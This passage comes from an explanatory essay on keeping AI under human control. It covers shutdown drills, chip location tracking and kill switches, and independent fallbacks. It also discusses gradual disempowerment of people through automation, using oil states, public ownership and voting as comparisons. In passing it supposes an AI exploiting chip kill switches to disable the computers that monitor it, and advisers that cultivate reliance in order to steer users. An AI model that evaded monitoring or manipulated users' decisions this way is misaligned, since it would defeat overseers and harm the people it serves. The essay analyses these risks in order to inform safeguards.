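Practicing a shutdown would also show how much people depend on a system. Suppose a grid company ran its network without AI for one day each month. If the dispatchers coped, the company would know that C was still low. If they struggled, it could train more of them while experienced people were still available. The drills would cause some disruption, but an untested plan can't provide this information.

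Chip tracking could help people find the machines. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips under export controls to have a way to verify their location. One method is to send a chip a message that only it can answer and measure how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a chip can delay its answer.

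Measurements from several places could narrow down the country but would rarely identify the building. Someone could also extract the secret key that a chip uses to sign its replies and put that key in another machine. Chips sold before a tracking rule took effect might not be able to support tracking. Tracking is therefore more useful for noticing that a large shipment has gone missing than for finding every copy of a system within an hour.

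Tracking alone also doesn't stop a chip from working. A chip could have a remote off switch too, or need a new licence every few weeks to keep working. Nvidia objected in August 2025 that kill switches in chips would create a weakness that hackers could exploit. An AI system could exploit it too, perhaps to turn off the computers people were using to monitor it. A licence that expires is harder to abuse, since nobody can use it to turn off a chip immediately, but for the same reason it might take weeks to stop a dangerous system. Whoever issued the licences would also have great power over everyone who used the chips.

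Fallback systems would make switching an AI system off less disruptive. A hospital might keep paper records and enough staff to work from them, and a grid company might keep manual controls. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a fallback has to be independent of whatever has failed. A second AI system from the same developer, in the same cloud, could fail for the same reason as the first or be shut down along with it.

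A country with excellent fallbacks could manage without AI but might still have no way to switch it off if robots had taken over all the repairs and chip-making, because the machines would no longer depend on people. To be able to both manage without AI and switch it off, people would also have to keep control of some step that the machines couldn't do without, such as making the chips or running their power stations.

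All of this costs money every year, but it helps only in an emergency that may never happen. A grid company that pays dispatchers to practise for a shutdown has higher costs than a competitor that has laid its dispatchers off. Unless regulators require every company to keep a fallback, those that keep one will be at a disadvantage.

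## How people could lose influence without any takeover

Competition puts a grid company at a disadvantage if it keeps its dispatchers. The same pressure could cause people to lose their influence over the physical world, even if every machine obeys its owner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen without any AI system seeking power or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

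Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But companies also need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives both a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. They think this need may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. The need would disappear if machines could do all the work.

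### What companies and governments need from people

For more than a century, about 60 percent of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending now makes up about 70 percent. Households can therefore outbid most other buyers for what they need. Suppose farmers and a data centre both want water from the same river. As long as households do most of the spending, they can pay enough for food that the farmers can afford the water. If nearly all income went to companies that spent it on computing, the data centre would get the water, even if nobody broke a law and no machine disobeyed an order.

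Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of lost influence. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer, but their share of all spending shrinks and they have less and less say in what gets built. In absolute disempowerment, competition from machines raises the price of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, though entertainment might be almost free.

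Governments have needed people as soldiers as well as taxpayers. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why rulers agreed to share power. He notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed large armies and higher taxes. Employers' growing need for educated workers also helped, as did greater equality, which gave the rich less to fear from poor voters. The evidence that rulers gave in to armed citizens is weaker, since countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. He concludes that the automation of work and rising inequality are the greatest threats to democracy, and that automated armies and cheaper repression would add to them.

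However, the causes that created democracy may not be the ones that keep it going. After Britain stopped conscripting soldiers in 1960, its citizens kept the vote. But the government still needed their taxes and work, so this example doesn't show what would happen if the government needed neither.

Culture has also depended on people, because until recently an idea could spread only if people repeated it. Ideas that ruined a community tended to die out with it. AI systems that write, recommend and summarise for one another could keep such ideas circulating. People's own culture might still flourish, but with little influence on the rest of society. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art than ever but have little influence within modern states.

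People could lose influence without anyone planning it. A company that waits for human approval of every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Expecting automation can also speed it up. If students expect AI to run the grid in ten years, fewer will train as grid engineers, and the shortage will give utilities another reason to automate.

### How one loss leads to another

Companies can use their wealth to influence the governments that might otherwise correct economic problems. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and public opinion. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can likewise spend some of its wealth on lobbying against limits on automation.

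Even a successful correction can create a new weakness. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The payments replace lost wages, but people's welfare now depends entirely on a government that no longer relies on their taxes and so has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) examines the tax side of this with an economic model fitted to 2023 data from the 27 EU countries. In the baseline version, automation raises both output and wages, but labour's share of income falls. The lower labour share worsens government deficits because labour is taxed more heavily than capital.

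Suppose, using made-up round numbers, that labour receives 60 percent of national income and pays 40 percent of it in tax, while capital receives the rest and pays 20 percent. The government collects 32 percent of national income, three-quarters of it from labour. If labour's share falls to 30 percent, the government collects only 26 percent, less than half of it from labour. To make up the difference, it would have to tax capital more, making it even more dependent on the owners of machines. This example doesn't cover how governments would treat their citizens after such a change, which is the part of the argument that most needs evidence.

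### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already rely largely on money that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Binder argues that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", whose rulers can ignore their people, as rulers with oil income often do. Military strength would no longer depend on population either. A small country with automated industry could outgun a much larger one without it, and if production doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the output.

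After decades of research, scholars still disagree about how oil affects a country's politics. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, report no consensus that oil harms democracy in general, but substantial evidence that it helps existing authoritarian governments stay in power. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian.

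What countries were like before they had oil explains much of the disagreement. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014 and found an apparent link between oil and less democracy when they left out earlier institutions. Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries in their study became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that oil has not fundamentally changed politics in Guyana, which has recently become a major producer.

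Norway, the best-known success, had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service before it found oil. It now has a public investment fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. If automation works like oil, it is more likely to entrench today's dictatorships than to bring down well-established democracies.

But Norway isn't the extreme case. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue there, compared with about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and Norwegians still staff the hospitals, the police and the oil platforms. A fully automated country would need its people less than any oil state does now.

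Dictatorships also treat their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. (*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, is therefore wrong to list Oman among the countries where oil wealth has left most citizens in abject poverty.)

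Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did in the 1970s. Oman's example is less reassuring if machines could detect and suppress a revolt without human soldiers, because a ruler would then lose that reason to provide welfare.

### Three answers to who decides

"Losing control" can mean that AI systems decide, or that a few people decide through AI systems. In a third possible outcome, the public decides through institutions that use AI. In the earlier example of the river whose dams an AI system runs, the towns might vote to use more water for their farms.

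| Who decides | What happens after the vote | Has humanity lost control? | Have most people lost their say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | The gates stay shut, whatever any person orders | Yes | Yes |
| A few people, through AI systems | The gates open only if the owners agree | No | Yes |
| The public, through institutions that use AI | The gates open | No | No |

Bales uses the word "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. On his definition, rule by a single human dictator doesn't count, because a human is still deciding. Bengio's safety report similarly defines loss of control as requiring that AI systems be outside anyone's control. A dictatorship with obedient machines would therefore be a political catastrophe but not a loss of human control in this sense. The towns might see little difference, since they would lose the water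 either way. But the remedies differ, because making AI systems more obedient would help prevent a loss of human control and could make a dictatorship worse.

A dictator today needs thousands of people to carry out orders, and they can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a dictator with a completely loyal force of drones and robots wouldn't face such refusals. Someone could also seize an automated army through instructions that insiders had hidden in its software, or build a new one.

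*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that countries might do best to insist that their rivals keep people in control of weapons. It also raises the question of whether a military AI system could be allowed to disobey. A system that refused unlawful orders would restore some of the protection that soldiers provide, but it would also give machines a veto over people.

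Rich companies might not restrain such a ruler. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, warns that an AI boom could create a new elite that depends on the ruler's favour. The owner of a data centre needs permits, land and a grid connection, and a ruler who can withhold all three has a lot of power over the owner.

The first two outcomes can be hard to tell apart. A minister may sign every plan that an AI system drafts, on the advice of a second AI system, under laws that a third one wrote. The minister is formally in charge but has real control only if they could understand an alternative, order it and see it carried out. Sienicki and Sienicki add that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. A country that has delegated its water planning to an AI system but could still take it back depends on the system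 but is not permanently disempowered.

### Whether ownership and votes would be enough

People might keep their influence without working if they owned the machines. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay every citizen a dividend. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites work by the economist Giacomo Corneo in which such a fund redistributes returns on capital with less economic damage than very high income taxes. Company taxes alone may be less reliable, because companies can shift profits abroad.

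Ownership protects people's income better than it protects their influence. Suppose a public fund and a group of private owners each hold half of all machines, and both earn 10 percent a year. The private owners reinvest everything, while the fund pays half of its earnings to citizens. After 30 years the fund is more than four times as large, but it owns only about 20 percent of the machines. Citizens are far richer but have much less influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

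The fund could avoid this by reinvesting more, or the government could tax the private owners. Both require a government that acts for the public, and the fund also depends on a government to enforce its property rights. *Position* argues that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose their reason to do so.

Voting is a stronger reason to think people could keep their influence. Rich democracies already spend enormous sums on retired people, who mostly neither work nor fight, partly because they vote in large numbers. So a group can keep its influence without being economically useful. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and governments created most pension schemes when they needed those workers. Every democracy so far has also needed some of its citizens to work or fight, so we don't know whether votes alone would be enough.

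*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a post on LessWrong, discusses research on the "protective belt" that civil society, the rule of law and organised political parties form around democracy. These institutions help explain why Norway coped well with its oil wealth, but they depend on people who can carry out a court's decision or organise a strike. If a government controlled automated police, a judge's order would protect a protester only if the machines obeyed the judge rather than the minister. Whether voting still gives people influence may therefore depend on who can give such machines orders. A democracy could settle that in law and in the machines' design before deploying them.

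### Whether AI could strengthen citizens

AI could also give ordinary people abilities that only the powerful have now. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer gains more from a free AI lawyer than a landlord who already has a lawyer. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep pace with automated companies and governments.

This reply is strongest where people lack knowledge. It is weaker where they lack land, electricity or the means to resist force, because advice can't replace those. The citizen's adviser may also come from a company with its own interests, and people may come to rely on it too much.

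*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes this reliance mathematically. At each step, a person follows the adviser's recommendation with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This probability rises as they use the adviser and falls when they stop. An adviser that encourages reliance today can therefore steer more of the person's decisions later, even if it can only send messages. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who is told to take a detour, guesses that there is traffic ahead and chooses a third route. That omission makes the adviser look more powerful than it may be in practice.

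*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used an automated analysis to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that the AI had distorted a user's view of reality or led them to act against their own values. It found signs of actually distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actually distorted actions in 0.018 percent. These rates are low, but in a service with 100 million conversations a day they would mean about 48,000 cases of distorted beliefs and 18,000 of distorted actions daily. Software development, the largest use, carried little risk.

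The study can't show whether people as a group are losing influence. A conversation in which Claude writes excellent code would count as harmless, but millions of such conversations could put programmers out of work, and the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* begins with that kind of job loss. The researchers also couldn't see most of what users did after a conversation ended, so they may have missed some harm.

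### Whether anyone would notice and stop it

If AI systems were competent and loyal, they could warn people that human influence was shrinking. They could also help rival companies or countries negotiate limits and check that everyone kept to them. This is a good reason to expect that people wouldn't lose control simply by failing to notice.

Knowing that people are losing influence may not be enough to stop the loss. An AI system that does what a company's director wants might warn the director that automating the last human jobs will weaken the public's influence. If competitors are automating anyway, it may also have to warn that refusing to automate would bankrupt the company. The system's user could also be someone who benefits from the change. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its user wants is not enough, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible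 plan for stopping the process.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection has some merit because the first people to lose their jobs would still have votes, savings and colleagues who could strike. A backlash could halt automation long before people became unnecessary. To keep it halted, a country would need to prevent other countries from pulling ahead, or accept that those countries would become richer and better armed.

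There is little good evidence about how much time people would have to intervene. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, an unreviewed LessWrong post, uses a simulation to argue that the opportunity will close around 2027. That date depends heavily on the assumptions of the post's author, who expects the post to be wrong in specific ways.

Losing skills could make it hard for people to correct course later. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this loss by assuming that people need some existing ability in order to learn, learn by practising, and forget what they don't practise. In the model, skills survive alongside weak AI but collapse once AI capability passes about 0.85 on the model's scale. Recovery is then hard because people have too little ability left to learn from. The exact threshold is unreliable because it depends on how the model represents ability.

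The assumption about forgetting has some support from medicine. The paper cites a study of doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to help them find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. When they worked without it, their detection rate was 21 percent lower than before the AI was introduced. The study only compared the two periods, so something else may have contributed to the decline. These doctors could presumably improve again with practice, but a country whose last grid dispatchers had retired would have to train new ones without anyone who had done the job.
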